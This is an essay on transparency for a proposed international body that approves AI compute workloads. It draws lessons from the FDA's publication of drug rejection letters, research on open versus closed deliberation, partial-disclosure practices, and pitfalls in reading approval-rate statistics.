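The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recently tried publishing its complete response letters, which tell a manufacturer why the agency can't approve a new drug in its current form. It used to keep these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Its regulations treated even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

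Companies could therefore describe their own rejections, and they left out a lot. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases gave only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies didn't mention the FDA's requests for a new trial 40% of the time, HMP Global Learning Network reported. More seriously, seven letters described higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

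The FDA published about 200 rejection letters in July 2025, all for drugs it had since approved. In September it posted another 89, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters promptly. At least one company changed its behaviour. In February 2026 Disc published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug for a rare disease, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. A company has little to gain from describing a rejection vaguely if the regulator will soon publish the full letter.

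Investors also benefited from the FDA's real-time release of drug rejection letters, perhaps more than patients did, as BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* argues. A compute pool would have to release its decisions to everyone at the same time, or people with early access could trade on them.

Drug companies soon challenged the policy. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in *Expert* (Eglovitch, 2026), argued that releasing letters for unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own rules and hindered discussion with applicants. An unnamed manufacturer filed a petition citing confidential details left in published letters, according to *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA paused releases in April 2026. In July, days after confirming the pause, it posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026). By November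 it appeared to have paused again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

Redaction also takes staff time. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, considered publishing the letters but decided against it, which he later blamed on a shortage of staff to redact them, not on industry objections. The amount of work looks manageable for a compute pool. If it refused 200 workloads a year and each letter took two days to redact, two full-time people could do it. The founding treaty should require publication and give applicants, say, ten days to propose cuts. The FDA's policy had no such firm legal basis, and the commissioner who championed it has since left.

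### Does openness make people accept decisions?

Officials can publish the reasons for a decision without opening the meeting where they made it. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested both practices in experiments where people read about decisions by representatives in a school. Openness made people more willing to accept the process, but careful reasons given after a closed meeting usually increased acceptance about as much as an open meeting did. An open meeting did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal exchange of arguments.

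The effect of openness also depends on what is being decided. In another experiment by de Fine Licht, with about 1,000 participants, openness did less to make the decision seem legitimate when the choice involved trade-offs with human life and wellbeing. Her earlier study of rationing in health care found that an open process tended to weaken trust. A dispute over a dangerous training run seems closer to these cases than to a school decision.

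Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen studied how people react to decisions made with an algorithm, including a refused visa. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection. An approval body might likewise gain more trust by explaining its decisions clearly than by publishing thousands of pages of training code.

These participants judged imaginary cases, while a company that loses a $100 million project has a much stronger reason to object. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found across many experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the result than on how it was made. Publishing reasons will therefore not satisfy most refused applicants, although it may help bystanders trust the approving body.

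Open meetings can also make compromise harder. Peter Carnevale and colleagues had pairs of men negotiate, some of them watched by the people they represented. The watched negotiators used more pressure and reached agreements that were worse for the two sides combined. James Cross found that governments in the EU's Council of Ministers took more extreme positions when they expected the public to see the record. A Chinese or American delegate who had publicly called a training run unacceptable would find it hard to approve a smaller version later.

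Publishing the record years afterwards also affects meetings. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to release transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to openly disagree with the chairman. Stephen Hansen and colleagues analysed 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006 and also found more conformity, but newer members seemed to prepare better. They judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

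Naming individuals may have a similar effect. In Vietnam, Edmund Malesky and colleagues arranged for an online newspaper to publish profiles of 144 randomly chosen members of the national assembly, with details of what they said there. On average this changed little, but in provinces with the most internet access, the profiled members spoke less and were less likely to be re-elected. Reviewers who can't risk offending a powerful government might react the same way.

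An approval body could therefore publish its reasons and the governments' final votes but keep its discussions private. It could also publish the full list of reviewers each year without naming who handled each application.

### Partial disclosure

Drug and food regulators already use several compromises between publishing and withholding decisions. The European Medicines Agency publishes assessment reports for both approved and refused drugs, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. Germany's regulator for vaccines and allergy treatments publishes its reasons for a refusal, but only the date if the company withdraws its application first, according to *Therapy Allergen Ordinance (TAO)*. A company that expects a refusal can therefore keep the reasons secret by withdrawing before the decision. A body that approves AI workloads could prevent this by publishing any serious concerns it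 raised before the withdrawal.

Canada also releases some information before a decision. Since 2004, officials reviewing a genetically modified crop have been able to post a summary during the review if the applicant agrees, according to *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology*. Applicants who need secrecy can decline, but this means the projects the public most wants to know about may go undisclosed.

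The approval body could publish redacted reasons that describe the toxin concern about the university's protein data without identifying the sequences. This would alert other laboratories to check their own data while giving little information to anyone designing a toxin.

Delayed publication suits commercial secrets, since a product plan loses most of its value to rivals once the product is on sale, but it works badly for dangerous methods. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in two years, which the 16 H100s that the drafts exempt from monitoring could complete in about three weeks. A small group might by then be able to use a method that only large laboratories can use now, so the body should withhold dangerous methods until experts judge them safe to release.

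An independent auditor could see everything the public can't, including military applications and reviewers' discussions. The auditor would publish general findings and report serious misconduct to all members. This would help the 58 countries that receive almost nothing under the November draft, provided neither the United States nor China could dismiss the auditor on its own. An auditor would also give spies one more target, so the auditor should read the most sensitive files on site.

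### What approval rates can show

Statistics reveal much less about each applicant than published files do, but they can be misleading. If the body approves 78% of applications from country A and 47% of those from country B, the two countries may simply be applying for different kinds of work, even though the gap looks like strong evidence of bias.

| Type of workload | Approved, country A | Approved, country B |
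|---|---|---|
| Small scientific runs | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Large general-purpose runs | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All workloads | 78 of 100 (78%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |

Country B has a higher approval rate in both categories. Its overall rate is lower only because it mostly applies for large runs, which the body usually refuses. The same thing happened in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap largely disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

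Sorting applications by type can also hide bias. If officials labelled country B's protein models "general-purpose" and country A's "scientific", each category might look fair despite the biased labelling. The auditor would need to check the labels against the original applications.

National gatekeepers distort approval rates too. A government that forwards only its ten best applications will have a higher rate than one that forwards everything. The body should also publish withdrawals and waiting times by country, since approval rates leave out unanswered applications.

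Approval rates by country would also be unreliable when countries submit few applications. Suppose two countries submit ten applications each, and the body approves eight from one and six from the other. Even if every application had the same 70% chance of approval, a gap of two or more would occur about 46% of the time. With 200 applications each, the same 20-point gap would almost never occur by chance. Most countries would submit only a few large training runs a year, so the body would have to combine several years or group countries by region. Grouping countries would also protect privacy, since a table showing one application and one refusal for Estonia would identify the applicant to anyone who knew Estonia's laboratories.

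The auditor could test for bias more directly by removing the country and applicant names from a sample of past applications and sending them to new reviewers. If the new reviewers approved 30% of country B's refused projects but only 10% of country A's, the original reviewers had probably been stricter with B. The applicant's identity can matter in safety refusals, so for those the auditor would have to check whether officials had accepted weaker evidence against applicants from some countries than from others.
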